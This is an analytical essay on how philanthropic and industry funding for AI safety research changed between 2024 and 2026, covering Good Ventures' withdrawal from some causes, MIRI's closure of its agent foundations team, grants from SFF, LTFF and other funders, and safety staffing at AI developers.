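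In 2024, the governance team launched its first open call for proposals. That year was disappointing for AI safety policy in the United States. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required developers to assess risks before deployment, and an organised lobby against safety regulation emerged. By contrast, Open Philanthropy thought technical research was becoming more fruitful, and it planned to expand its technical grants in 2025.

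### What Good Ventures stopped funding in 2024

In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" and would not take on new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it dropped made up less than 5% of its annual giving, and less than 10% of any one focus area. The foundation said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It stressed that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff, and that the decision didn't reflect the value of the work.

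The 10% limit means the withdrawal can't explain much of the fall in technical grants. A tenth of the $46 million AI budget for 2023 is $4.6 million, while Barnes's figures fall by $32.6 million between 2023 and 2024. Some of the organisations that lost support weren't funded from the AI budget. Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the online forum LessWrong, received $4.5 million in 2022 from a budget for growing the effective altruism community.

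But a cut that is small for Good Ventures could be very large for agent foundations. The eight full-time equivalents in McAleese's narrowest count for 2025 would cost only $1.6 million a year at $200,000 each. Good Ventures could have stopped funding all of them and stayed well under its limit.

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of what they had dropped, as *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) noted. The fullest account comes from Benjamin Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (2024). Todd had just advised on a grant round at another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and used categories of his own:

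- many Republican-leaning think tanks
- "post-alignment" causes, such as whether digital minds can be conscious
- the rationality community, including LessWrong, Lightcone, the Center for Applied Rationality and MIRI
- outreach to high-school students

The rationality community is a loose network of people interested in reasoning well, many of whom took up AI risk early. MIRI, which is part of this community and had previously received Open Philanthropy funding, did much of the early work on agent foundations. The list also includes governance organisations, so the withdrawal did not simply move money from conceptual research to policy.

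Moskovitz explained the decision in the comments on *Linkpost An update from Good Ventures* (2024), a post by Alexander Berger, who led Open Philanthropy, sharing the news. Moskovitz wrote that energy, attention and political influence were scarcer than money, and that every grant used up some of them. Good Ventures had therefore cut funding where it had little conviction and expected the most trouble. He also objected to the rationality community's habit of making room for people with fringe opinions, and wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore".

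Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, replied that this was closer to a blacklist than a narrowing of priorities. Lightcone worked on AI safety, which remained a priority for Good Ventures, but could no longer get a grant for it. Habryka would have preferred the funder to judge each group by its effect on AI risk. Moskovitz answered that Good Ventures had first tried to make finer distinctions, but this had failed because early impressions of a grant did not reliably predict how it would turn out and there was no time to get to know every grantee. Habryka later wrote that several Open Philanthropy staff had confirmed that it could rarely fund an organisation that did any work in an excluded area.

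They also disagreed about how dropping unusual subjects such as decision theory would affect the wider field. Habryka thought that the field would lose both talent and money, and that these subjects had first attracted some of its other major donors. Moskovitz found it implausible that those donors had depended on Open Philanthropy's example, and thought the subjects were putting other funders off. Neither had much evidence beyond the donors they knew personally.

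In October 2025, Good Ventures partly reversed the decision. It reopened funding for work on digital minds and agreed to consider right-of-centre AI policy and a few smaller areas case by case. The announcement did not mention the rationality community or agent foundations.

Todd also left agent foundations off the list of dropped categories, and mentioned it separately among organisations that Open Philanthropy had decided were "below their funding bar for whatever reason (e.g. most agent foundations work)". This suggests that MIRI lost access to Good Ventures' money because of the community it belonged to, while most other agent foundations groups were turned down because Open Philanthropy's staff did not rate their work highly enough. If Moskovitz changed his mind, that would remove only the first obstacle. The evidence for this distinction is one parenthetical remark by a well-informed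 outsider, and Todd added that Open Philanthropy could be wrong about some of the organisations below its bar.

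## What happened to the people and organisations doing agent foundations?

For years MIRI was the main employer in agent foundations, but it parted with its agent foundations team in June 2024. It could have afforded to keep the team even without Good Ventures' support, but its leaders no longer expected the research to produce results in time and wanted to focus on policy and public communication. At least some of the researchers carried on independently, and a few small organisations work on related theory.

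### MIRI's research up to 2022

MIRI's founders set out in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent system would be more moral. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, came to think this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. According to MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, agent foundations was its main focus from 2013 to 2017. For the next three years, MIRI put most of its effort into a more engineering-heavy programme, which it kept largely private.

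That programme looked for a new way to build AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the method of small repeated corrections used to train neural networks. In late 2019, MIRI reported that donors had helped it double its alignment research team in two years. A year later, MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Part of the trouble was that the work was going too slowly, given how soon they thought very capable AI might arrive. Soares was unsure whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory.

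This was not a judgement on agent foundations, which MIRI had continued on a smaller scale. Two of the results MIRI was proudest of in 2020 came from that work. Both address the problem that a real agent is part of the world it has to model.

Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" represent an agent and its environment as a table. Each row is something the agent could do, each column is a way the rest of the world could be, and each cell is the world that results. The same situation gives different tables depending on what counts as the agent (a whole company, say, or only its director), so the theory can describe how one agent can be part of another. In the textbook model, by contrast, an agent and its environment exchange signals through a fixed channel, like a chess program and its opponent exchanging moves.

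Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed "infra-Bayesianism" for agents that may have no correct hypothesis. An ordinary Bayesian reasoner divides its belief among complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees of good performance assume that one of them is true. An agent that is a small part of the world can't hold a complete description of it. In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can leave some things unspecified, and the agent picks the action that does best in the worst case the hypothesis allows.

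MIRI says it began to pull back from alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Over the following two years, it kept the agent foundations team at the same size and did not try to expand it.

### Why MIRI put policy first

In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, who had become MIRI's chief executive the previous autumn, announced that it would pursue policy, communication and research, with research probably the lowest priority. The policy goal was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI's *2024 Communications Strategy* (2024) stated the goal more bluntly as convincing major powers to shut down the development of frontier AI worldwide.

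Bourgon argued for the policy work on the grounds that MIRI thought it was very unlikely to succeed, but still more likely to than any other plan it knew of, including alignment research.

MIRI was pessimistic about research because progress was slow across the whole field and timelines to artificial general intelligence (AGI) seemed short. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected. In a poll of most MIRI researchers in autumn 2023, the median estimate was that AGI would arrive in 9 years. The mean was 14.6 years, raised by one answer of 52.

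Meanwhile, the public and politicians had taken the risk of extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum that the majority leader opened by asking participants for their probability of doom.

Soares and Yudkowsky also believe that humanity shouldn't attempt technical alignment at its present level of intelligence, and should first work on enhancing human cognition. Longer timelines alone might therefore not have persuaded them to back agent foundations again.

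In its January statement, MIRI still promised to continue alignment research, and in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) it said it was supporting various technical programmes. Two months later, MIRI announced that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of June to work independently. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team, but had grown increasingly pessimistic about its chances of achieving significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it independent while MIRI handled its money and legal status, but decided against both.

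### Was money the reason?

The table below uses tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*.

| Year | Contributions | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $7.6 million | $7.7 million | $9.6 million |
| 2021 | $25.8 million | $6.8 million | $29.6 million |
| 2022 | $1.6 million | $5.3 million | $23.8 million |
| 2023 | $1.2 million | $6.9 million | $19.7 million |
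| 2024 | $0.6 million | $6.5 million | $15.2 million |

In 2024, all donors together gave MIRI one seventh of the $4.38 million that Open Philanthropy alone had given it in 2020. But because of donations it received in 2021, MIRI started 2024 with net assets equal to nearly three years of spending.

MIRI also didn't save much by closing the team. It spent only 5% less in 2024 than in 2023, and in 2025 its spending rose to about $7.1 million as it hired for its new work. MIRI's explanation that it had lost hope in the research fits these figures much better than a shortage of money does. Still, shrinking reserves give an organisation more reason to drop work it doubts, so the fall in donations may have contributed.

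### Disagreement with the decision

Lisa Thiergart, then at MIRI, dissented in a footnote to MIRI's strategy update. Thiergart supported a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength over the longer term. Thiergart argued that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and use its experience in agent foundations to build theoretical frameworks that could support regulation.

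Some staff also defend what the team achieved. One employee, expressing a personal view more than a year after the closure, called the team a "slam dunk" at the time, because many of its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency elsewhere in AI. The same employee said the research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. Praise for the team doesn't really conflict with the decision to close it, since a team can do influential work and still be unlikely to solve the problem within ten years.

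A reader of the June announcement asked why an organisation that wants to pause AI wouldn't also pay for research to make use of the extra time. Rob Bensinger, who works on MIRI's communications, replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep funding it, although he thought the team's existence did more good than harm.

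Others doubted that anyone had tried hard enough to justify giving up. One commenter on the January statement estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. If so, their failure would be weak evidence that the problem is too hard. The commenter added that conceptual progress often comes suddenly, as it did for Newton and Einstein. The small number of attempts does seem to me to weaken the case that the problem is too hard, but the historical examples are less convincing, because people remember the sudden breakthroughs and forget the theorists who never had one.

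Another commenter accepted MIRI's verdict on its own research but not on theory in general. This person remained optimistic about four programmes:

- natural abstractions, the theory of abstract concepts that Wentworth works on
- singular learning theory, which studies how the geometry of a learning problem shapes what a model learns
- computational mechanics, which studies what a system has to keep track of in order to predict its data
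- incomplete preferences, which concerns agents that can't rank every pair of options

The commenter thought Soares and Yudkowsky had paid attention only to natural abstractions. Singular learning theory and computational mechanics also make predictions that researchers can check on neural networks today. Researchers get feedback on these theories much faster than on a theory of idealised agents, so MIRI's complaint about slow progress applies less to them.

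### MIRI since the change

MIRI's *Team* page listed 26 people in spring 2026. The table groups them by job title.

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| Communications, writing and outreach | 10 |
| Leadership | 5 |
| Technical governance research | 4 |
| Other research | 4 |
| Operations | 2 |
| Data science | 1 |

MIRI therefore employed at most about four people, or 15% of its staff, mainly for alignment research. They include Sam Eisenstat and Benya Fallenstein, who have both published on agent foundations. MIRI's claim that it never stopped alignment research entirely is credible, but the amount of research is small.

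Most of what MIRI now calls research is governance work. MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2025) reports that the organisation spent $5.0 million on its research and outreach programmes in 2024, with at least 35% going to each. It describes the research programme as technical analysis to support AI governance, such as work on how countries could verify an international agreement on AI. MIRI spent $57,000 on lobbying, less than 1% of its total spending that year.

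In 2025, MIRI focused on promoting *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestselling book by Yudkowsky and Soares. Its governance team drafted an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a channel for AI news and analysis and reported that the governance team had six new papers. In autumn 2026, the latest posts on MIRI's website were about policy and communication, and included a memo on China's willingness to negotiate over AI.

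MIRI wasn't sure that donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for this work. In December 2025, it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. MIRI (2025) expected to end the year with $10 million in reserves before any new donations, and projected spending of about $8 million in 2026.

MIRI's 2025 fundraiser brought in $3.4 million, including $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), an anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million. Together with the expected reserves, this comes to about $26 million, enough for three years at the projected rate of spending.

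Moskovitz's gift is surprising because he said in 2024 that he did not want to be responsible for the rationality community. It suggests that he no longer objects to funding MIRI, at least for its present work. But MIRI had already given up its agent foundations team by then, so the gift is weak evidence of whether he would support that research.

### Where the researchers went

Of the former team members, Abram Demski is the easiest to trace. *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) reports that Demski had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not secured new funding. Demski had spent much of that year's research time on discussions about closing the team, and then on applying for grants and jobs. Demski set up a Patreon page so that supporters could pay for the research directly.

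Demski and Garrabrant both left MIRI halfway through 2024, but ProPublica's figures show total compensation for that year of $302,000 for Demski and $520,000 for Garrabrant, who had received $207,000 in 2023. A likely explanation is that MIRI made payments to them when they left, which may have softened the loss of salary.

Demski kept working on "tiling", the problem of determining when an agent that can modify itself will preserve properties such as safety. An AI system deciding whether to replace itself with an improved version has to judge whether to trust the successor, even though the successor may be able to reason in ways that it can't. If the agent acts only on what it can prove, it has trouble justifying trust even in an exact copy of itself, because a consistent system of mathematics strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Demski looks for conditions under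 which trust is still justified, and hopes they will also help people decide when to trust an AI.

By 2025, Demski had found grants and donations to cover that year and the next. *Understanding Trust Project Update* describes Demski's progress since leaving MIRI and a new appeal for 2027 funding on Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects. Demski's 2024 paper treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects are known and certain. The 2025 paper allows any action to have some chance of disrupting the agent's own computation, which is closer to the situation of a physical machine.

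The tiling work now depends heavily on Demski, who wrote in Manifund's *Understanding Trust* that the other researchers once involved had moved on, and who knew of nobody else continuing it except some students.

One advantage of leaving is that Demski's new work is more public. Demski had tired of secret research at MIRI, where it was never clear how a good result would help anyone. Secrecy also cut researchers off from outside feedback, which Demski thought slowed them down.

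The team didn't immediately form a new organisation. In mid-2024, someone helping its members find a legal home wrote that the members had not agreed on a leader or an agenda, and would most likely work as individual researchers under an umbrella organisation. This person had drafted an open letter against the closure, but decided after talking to the team that the researchers would be better off raising their own money than staying at an organisation with little hope in their work. Another commenter thought the split could attract funders who disliked MIRI's politics.

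Other MIRI researchers moved into different kinds of work. Peter Barnett, a research fellow in 2023, is now a technical governance researcher at MIRI. Evan Hubinger, who analysed proposals for training safe AI while at MIRI, had already left for Anthropic, where the work is mainly empirical. By contrast, Gretta Duleba, who had built up MIRI's communications team and helped with the book, began full-time alignment research with Wentworth in January 2026 and soon left MIRI to work independently.

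### The small groups

Six small organisations do most of the theoretical work based at institutions other than universities and AI developers. The staff figures are McAleese's estimates for 2025.

| Group | Founded | FTEs | What it studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | 2023 | 8 | How structure forms inside a model during training |
| Dovetail | By 2022 | 5 | Mathematical theory of agents |
| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | 4 | How to formalise explanations of a neural network's behaviour |
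| CORAL | By 2022 | 2 | Mathematical theory of learning agents, including infra-Bayesianism |
| Simplex | 2024 | 2 | How models represent the process that generates their data |
| Orthogonal | 2023 | 1 | How to state a goal in mathematics that an AI could safely pursue |

Of the three agent foundations groups (Dovetail, CORAL and Orthogonal), CORAL has the most direct link to MIRI, because its leader, Kosoy, worked on infra-Bayesianism as a MIRI research associate. Timaeus uses singular learning theory and Simplex uses computational mechanics, and both test their ideas on trained networks.

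The Alignment Research Center received funding from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Its founder and best-known theorist, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 to become head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Several of the other groups have relied on grants from small funds.

The ILIAD conference, first held in 2024, gives theorists from these groups and independent researchers a place to meet and publish. Demski wrote both his 2024 and 2025 papers for it. The conference partly replaces what a shared employer used to provide, but it can't pay researchers' salaries.

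### Did the number of researchers fall?

MIRI has hardly shrunk, though its work has changed. It employed 28 people in 2024, including those who left that year, and listed 26 in spring 2026.

The fall in agent foundations from 17 FTEs in 2022 to 8 in 2025 in McAleese's table probably exaggerates the loss of people. The table counts all 10 of MIRI's technical researchers in 2022 as agent foundations, though some, like Hubinger, worked on other things. It also omits the people who stayed in the field after the team closed. If about half of MIRI's 10 did agent foundations, the 2022 total was about 12. Adding Demski, Garrabrant, Eisenstat and Fallenstein to the 8 in 2025 also gives 12.

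This estimate is rough because it assumes that Garrabrant continued as planned and that Eisenstat and Fallenstein still work on agent foundations. If I am wrong about one or two of them, the total fell noticeably instead of staying flat. Demski's account of the tiling work suggests that some people did leave. My best guess is that the number of people fell slightly, while the number with a steady salary for this research fell much more.

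## What did the smaller philanthropic funders pay for?

Smaller funders replaced some of the money that Good Ventures withdrew in 2024, but most of what they gave went to governance. In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) gave about $1.7 million to agent foundations research, up from $0.1 million the year before, and ten times as much to governance groups. Meanwhile, the Long-Term Future Fund, which had supported many individual researchers, cut its grants by about four fifths.

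### How SFF combines its evaluators' opinions

SFF organises applications and evaluations for donors, who then make the grants. Until 2026, nearly all the money came from Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve evaluators chose that year's grants. Each evaluator estimates how much good an applicant's first dollar would do and how quickly the benefit of each further dollar falls. Tallinn makes similar estimates for the evaluators, and these determine how much money each one directs. Software then takes the evaluators in turn, repeatedly giving a small amount of each one's money to the applicant that evaluator thinks would do the most good with it. Tallinn can adjust the results before they become final.

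An applicant therefore benefits more from one enthusiastic evaluator than from general approval. Suppose six evaluators direct equal sums, and all value the best ordinary use of money at 4 points per dollar. Five consider a certain theory group worthless. The sixth values the group's first dollar at 10 points and each later dollar at steadily less, reaching zero at $200,000. The sixth evaluator's money goes to the group until the next dollar is worth only 4 points, which happens at $120,000. If the software averaged the six opinions first, the group's first dollar would be worth only about 1.7 points, and the group would get nothing.

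SFF runs one simulated evaluator that averages everyone's opinions, but in 2025 it directed only $3.6 million of the $34.3 million. A few supporters can make a large difference to a grantee. For example, MIRI received $46,000 from the six evaluators on SFF's main panel and $1.56 million from three on a smaller panel concerned with freedom.

This method should help agent foundations, which most funders doubt but a few people value highly. But it helps unusual governance projects just as much, and Tallinn's own priorities lean towards governance. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists liability laws, certification of data centres, speed limits on AI and off-switches among his priorities.

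### How much SFF gave

The first three totals below come from adding up the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants. The others are the fund's own annual figures, as Manifund reports them.

| Year | SFF total, all causes |
|---|---|
| 2020 | $5.4 million |
| 2021 | $19.4 million |
| 2022 | $18.2 million |
| 2023 | $33 million |
| 2024 | $41 million |
| 2025 | $35 million |
| 2026 | $64 million |

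About $16.6 million of the 2024 total came from a separate committee, whose largest grant was $4 million to Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. The dip in 2025 therefore does not mean that the main evaluation round shrank. However, $9.7 million of the 2025 money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money elsewhere.

The 2026 figure covers the main round, which recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants after SFF revised it in October. SFF had expected to give $14–28 million. The round was so large partly because Dustin Moskovitz, whose money also funds Good Ventures, joined as a second donor and contributed $29.0 million. Tallinn contributed the other $34.1 million.

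### What the 2025 grants paid for

AI received most of SFF's money in 2025, an estimated $29.4 million (86%) of the $34.2 million in one breakdown of the round. The breakdown assigned each of 89 organisations one or two causes after a look at its website. The estimate is the midpoint between $28.2 million, which counts only organisations that clearly work mainly on AI, and $30.6 million, which adds the full grant of every organisation for which AI is one of two causes. Biosecurity came second, at about $2.6 million.

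The table below divides the AI grants by kind of work. Each grant, including any matching pledge, counts in full under the kind of work that takes up most of the recipient's effort. Forecasting about AI counts as governance, as it does in McAleese's headcounts, and MIRI also counts as governance. Recipients that combine several kinds of work, or whose work is hard to identify, share a separate row. The AI total, which excludes biosecurity, longevity, general forecasting and other causes, is $29.7 million, close to the midpoint above.

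| Kind of work, 2025 | Amount | Share | Largest recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | $16.8 million | 56% | AI Futures Project, AI Policy Institute, MIRI |
| Mixed or unclear | $4.6 million | 15% | Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, ACS |
| Field-building | $3.4 million | 11% | Lightcone Infrastructure, PIBBSS |
| Empirical research | $3.2 million | 11% | Palisade Research, FAR AI |
| Conceptual research | $1.8 million | 6% | Sam Eisenstat's research programme, John Wentworth |

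Governance is the largest category under any reasonable rule for classifying recipients. Its two most debatable recipients are MIRI, which still does some alignment research, and the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI might develop. Without them, governance would still have 44% of the money.

The conceptual share depends more on the rule. ACS, PIBBSS, Timaeus and the Topos Institute, which does mathematical research, all do some theoretical work. Counting all four as conceptual would raise the share from 6% to 13–14%.

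Nearly all of the conceptual money, about $1.67 million, went to agent foundations. Eisenstat's programme received $593,000, Wentworth $258,000, and Wentworth's collaborator David Lorell $230,000. The rest went to James Payor, Vanessa Kosoy's group CORAL, and the Agent Foundations Field Network. None of these grants required the recipient to find matching donations.

SFF put 6% of its budget into conceptual research, about three times the share in Open Philanthropy's 2022 AI budget. The dollar amounts were much closer, $1.8 million and $1.5 million, because SFF's budget was much smaller.

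### The FTX Future Fund

For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund was one of the largest funders of AI safety. It opened in February with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and closed in November, when FTX went bankrupt. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts its AI safety grants at $20 million for February to June and $32 million for February to August. The higher figure exceeds SFF's total giving to all causes that year.

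Some recipients may never have received the full amount, and many had to return money paid after 11 August. The fund's largest AI safety grants included $5 million to Ought for Elicit, a research assistant based on language models. It also gave $1.5 million to Lionel Levine at Cornell University for research on alignment theory, as much as Open Philanthropy gave the Alignment Research Center in 2022. Losing a funder willing to make theory grants of that size probably mattered more to conceptual research than one would guess from the fund's total.

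### The Long-Term Future Fund and individual researchers

The Long-Term Future Fund made much smaller grants, with a median of about $25,000 for AI safety. Many recipients were individuals with no employer to apply on their behalf.

From January 2022 to April 2023, the fund paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants, according to Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who managed it. Over the next eleven months it paid out $5.36 million in 141 grants, according to Zhang, Parikh and colleagues. The average grant stayed at about $38,000, but monthly spending fell from $760,000 to $490,000, and the share of applications accepted fell from 37% to 19%.

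The Long-Term Future Fund's managers raised their standards at the end of 2022 because less money was available for work on the long-term future, and again in 2023 because the fund itself was short of cash. Open Philanthropy had supplied about 40% of the fund's income in 2022. In 2023, the two organisations began to separate, and Open Philanthropy switched to matching other people's donations, adding $2 for every $1 donated, up to $3.5 million. EA Funds, which runs the fund, announced in December 2023 that donors had used up the full amount.

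Zhang and colleagues described seven grants in detail:

- Two paid for experiments on models. One gave Joshua Clymer $1,500 to rent chips for a test of whether models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks also follow them on hard ones. The other continued a stipend of $40,000 every six months for Logan Smith, whose team looked for interpretable features inside language models.
- One paid $40,000 to turn largely finished research on interpreting and steering models into academic papers, with help from outside writers.
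- Two paid for outreach and online resources, including $121,575 for Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety.
- One paid a student's tuition during a master's degree focused on technical AI governance.
- One paid for research on biosecurity.

None of the seven grants was for agent foundations. The managers picked these grants because they were interesting, so the selection doesn't show how the whole budget divided. It does show that a small fund for individuals isn't necessarily a fund for theory. Experiments can also be cheap, and a grantmaker can easily justify funding a promising newcomer who needs a few thousand dollars for computing.

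Manifund puts the fund's giving at about $5–6 million a year through 2024, spread over 100 to 200 grants a year. In 2025 the fund made 20 grants worth $1.2 million. Its public database is missing some grants from other years, but a separate chart of payouts shows the same total for 2025, so giving probably did fall.

A lack of money can't be the whole explanation for the fall. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) closed in August 2026, it still had about $3.7 million, three times what it had given in 2025. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that the managers had decided to step back and thought donors had trusted them personally to spend the money. Manifund adds that the fund closed partly because of institutional friction over grants to individuals, for-profit companies and work close to policy. Friction over grants to individuals particularly affects independent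 theorists.

The Transformative AI Fund replaced it the same month, with one full-time manager and about $0.9 million from the old fund. EA Funds expects a lot of philanthropic money to arrive soon and thinks the field has too few organisations to use it. The new fund therefore makes early-stage grants, typically $10,000 to $150,000, to individuals as well as organisations. It had not published any grants by 1 November 2026.

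By then, much of the money for newcomers came from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants at scale in 2026. It had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants, more than the Long-Term Future Fund gave in a typical year. BlueDot's career grants help people move into AI safety or biosecurity, so they are a poor substitute for funding an established theorist year after year. BlueDot depends heavily on Coefficient Giving, which gave it $25.6 million over three years.

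### Lightcone Commons and the Corrigibility Research Fund

Oliver Habryka's Lightcone Commons, announced in July 2026, uses a system similar to SFF's but is open to anyone who gives at least $100,000 a year. It charges donors 5% on top of their grants, including 2% for the evaluators. Habryka expected to arrange about $20 million of grants in the first round, and by November the expected total had grown to about $45 million.

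Tallinn and Moskovitz both contributed to the first round, so some of this money comes from the same people as SFF's. The Long-Term Future Fund contributed about $2 million of its remaining money. Lightcone Commons had not published its recipients by 1 November, so the round cannot be divided by kind of work. Its evaluators include Soares and Yudkowsky, who know agent foundations well but lost hope in it at MIRI, so their involvement is weak evidence that theorists will do well in the round.

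The Corrigibility Research Fund, a smaller programme at Habryka's organisation, Lightcone Infrastructure, is closer to conceptual research. It pays for work on how to build AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. Its first round in 2026 awarded $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants. It also paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work and hoped to award at least $60,000 more in December. The $207,000 awarded so far would employ about one researcher for a year. The fund might still influence what people work on, because a prize can attract more researchers to a problem than it pays.

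A few other funders support theory, but they publish too few figures to calculate a total. The organisers of the ILIAD conference offer grants for foundational alignment research, including to people outside universities, without saying how large the grants are. The Astera Institute's main AI safety grantee is Simplex, which uses computational mechanics.

### Funders that lean towards governance

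The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021, which could have made it one of the biggest funders in the field. Its 2025 grants totaled only $7.1 million, in eight awards. The largest were $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1.95 million to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Another $1 million went to HITRECORD, a media company.

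FLI's grants through SFF show the same preference. In the second half of 2023, it gave a total of $1.5 million to three policy groups (the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, The Future Society and the Oxford China Policy Lab) and to AI Impacts, which works on forecasting. In 2024, FLI gave $1 million for research on "flexible hardware-enabled governors", devices that could enforce rules on how people use AI chips. This is engineering work with a governance purpose. FLI also supports doctoral students in technical safety, but in autumn 2026 it stopped taking applications while it reconsidered the programme.

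The Astralis Foundation, a British nonprofit that pools money from more than a dozen donors, has grown much faster. It gave out more than $30 million in its first 18 months and planned to give about $100 million in 2026. Astralis concentrates on international cooperation and on building AI safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe. Its named grantees include the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the European team of the Institute for Law & AI. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, also planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. That figure includes animal welfare and other causes, but governance is Macroscopic's only named AI programme.

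If Astralis meets its target, it will give more in one year than SFF did in 2024 and 2025 combined. These newer funders therefore reinforce SFF's lean towards governance.

### Did the small funds make up for the withdrawals?

Good Ventures did not publish how much it withdrew. A direct way to look for replacement money is to follow SFF's grants to agent foundations and to three rationality-community organisations: Lightcone Infrastructure, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) and MIRI.

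| Year | Lightcone and CFAR | MIRI | Agent foundations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.1 million | 0 | $0.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 2024 | $2.2 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million | $2.4 million |
| 2025 | $1.3 million | $1.6 million | $1.7 million | $4.6 million |
| 2026 | $3.7 million | 0 | $1.9 million | $5.6 million |

The 2023 row leaves out Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme whose main funder was Tallinn, so theorists may have received more that year than the row shows. The 2024 row leaves out $200,000 that Lightcone received for chip hardware.

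SFF gave these groups $2.2 million more in 2025 than in 2024, but the Long-Term Future Fund's total giving fell by about $4.3 million. McAleese estimated that two thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants were for AI safety, which would mean those grants fell by about $2.9 million. The two funds together therefore probably gave the field less, even without counting anything Good Ventures had stopped paying for.

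Agent foundations did better than that comparison suggests. SFF's $1.7 million would fund the eight people in McAleese's narrowest count for about a year, and it is more than SFF had given the subject in the previous four years combined. It is also probably enough to replace whatever agent foundations lost from Good Ventures in 2024, because Open Philanthropy had already been turning down most of this work.

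Lightcone did worse, as its SFF funding fell to $1.3 million in 2025, and half of that depended on matching donations. Open Philanthropy had given it $4.5 million in 2022. MIRI's $1.6 million helped the organization but did not add to funding for theory, since MIRI had already parted with its agent foundations team.

Some right-of-centre policy groups, another category that Good Ventures stopped funding, also received more money. SFF's support for one such think tank, the Foundation for American Innovation, rose from $518,000 in 2024 to $777,000 in 2025 and $1.04 million in 2026.

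The increase in 2026 came from Moskovitz, who paid for $4.8 million of the $5.6 million in the table's last row, including $3.0 million for Lightcone and 93% of the money for agent foundations. Tallinn might have paid for more of these grants if Moskovitz hadn't joined, since SFF's system divides applicants between the two donors. Still, Moskovitz had stopped funding these groups in 2024, and two years later he was paying for most of their SFF grants, with outside evaluators choosing the recipients instead of Open Philanthropy's staff.

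The new money is not very secure for its recipients. Only three of the six recipients of agent foundations grants in 2025 are on the 2026 list, which does not include CORAL or Lorell. More than half of the 2026 money went to one group, Dovetail. SFF recommended a grant to Wentworth but withdrew it in October 2026, saying it objected to some of Wentworth's public statements. Wentworth had already received an early payment but won't get the rest.

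## What kinds of safety work do AI developers staff and fund?

AI developers fund safety research mainly by hiring people, whose incomes are then steadier than those of independent theorists on grants. Most of these employees run experiments, test models or build safeguards for products. Google DeepMind also produces some theory, and OpenAI has begun paying outsiders to do conceptual research.

### How many people work on safety, and on what?

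McAleese (2025) estimated that Anthropic had 40 full-time-equivalent technical safety staff, Google DeepMind 30 and OpenAI 15, and the companies have published little that could replace these estimates. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades developers on safety, asked each company how many technical staff its safety teams had. OpenAI and Anthropic named their teams but gave no numbers, and the published survey has no answer from Google DeepMind.

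In August 2024, a member of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team said that any figure from 30 to 50 was defensible for the team's size, depending on where one drew its boundary. The range excluded people working on the safety of current products. The team had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% in the first part of 2024, so McAleese's estimate of 30 is probably too low, and the commenter who suggested more than 40 was probably closer. In a February 2025 hiring post, Google DeepMind guessed that Anthropic's safety team was substantially larger than its own, which suggests that 40 is too low for Anthropic.

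Olson's newspaper column has a much higher count. According to Mentat, a site that summarises AI news, Olson found about 373 full-time safety staff at four developers in March 2026, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. About 200 of them worked at OpenAI, and two or three at xAI.

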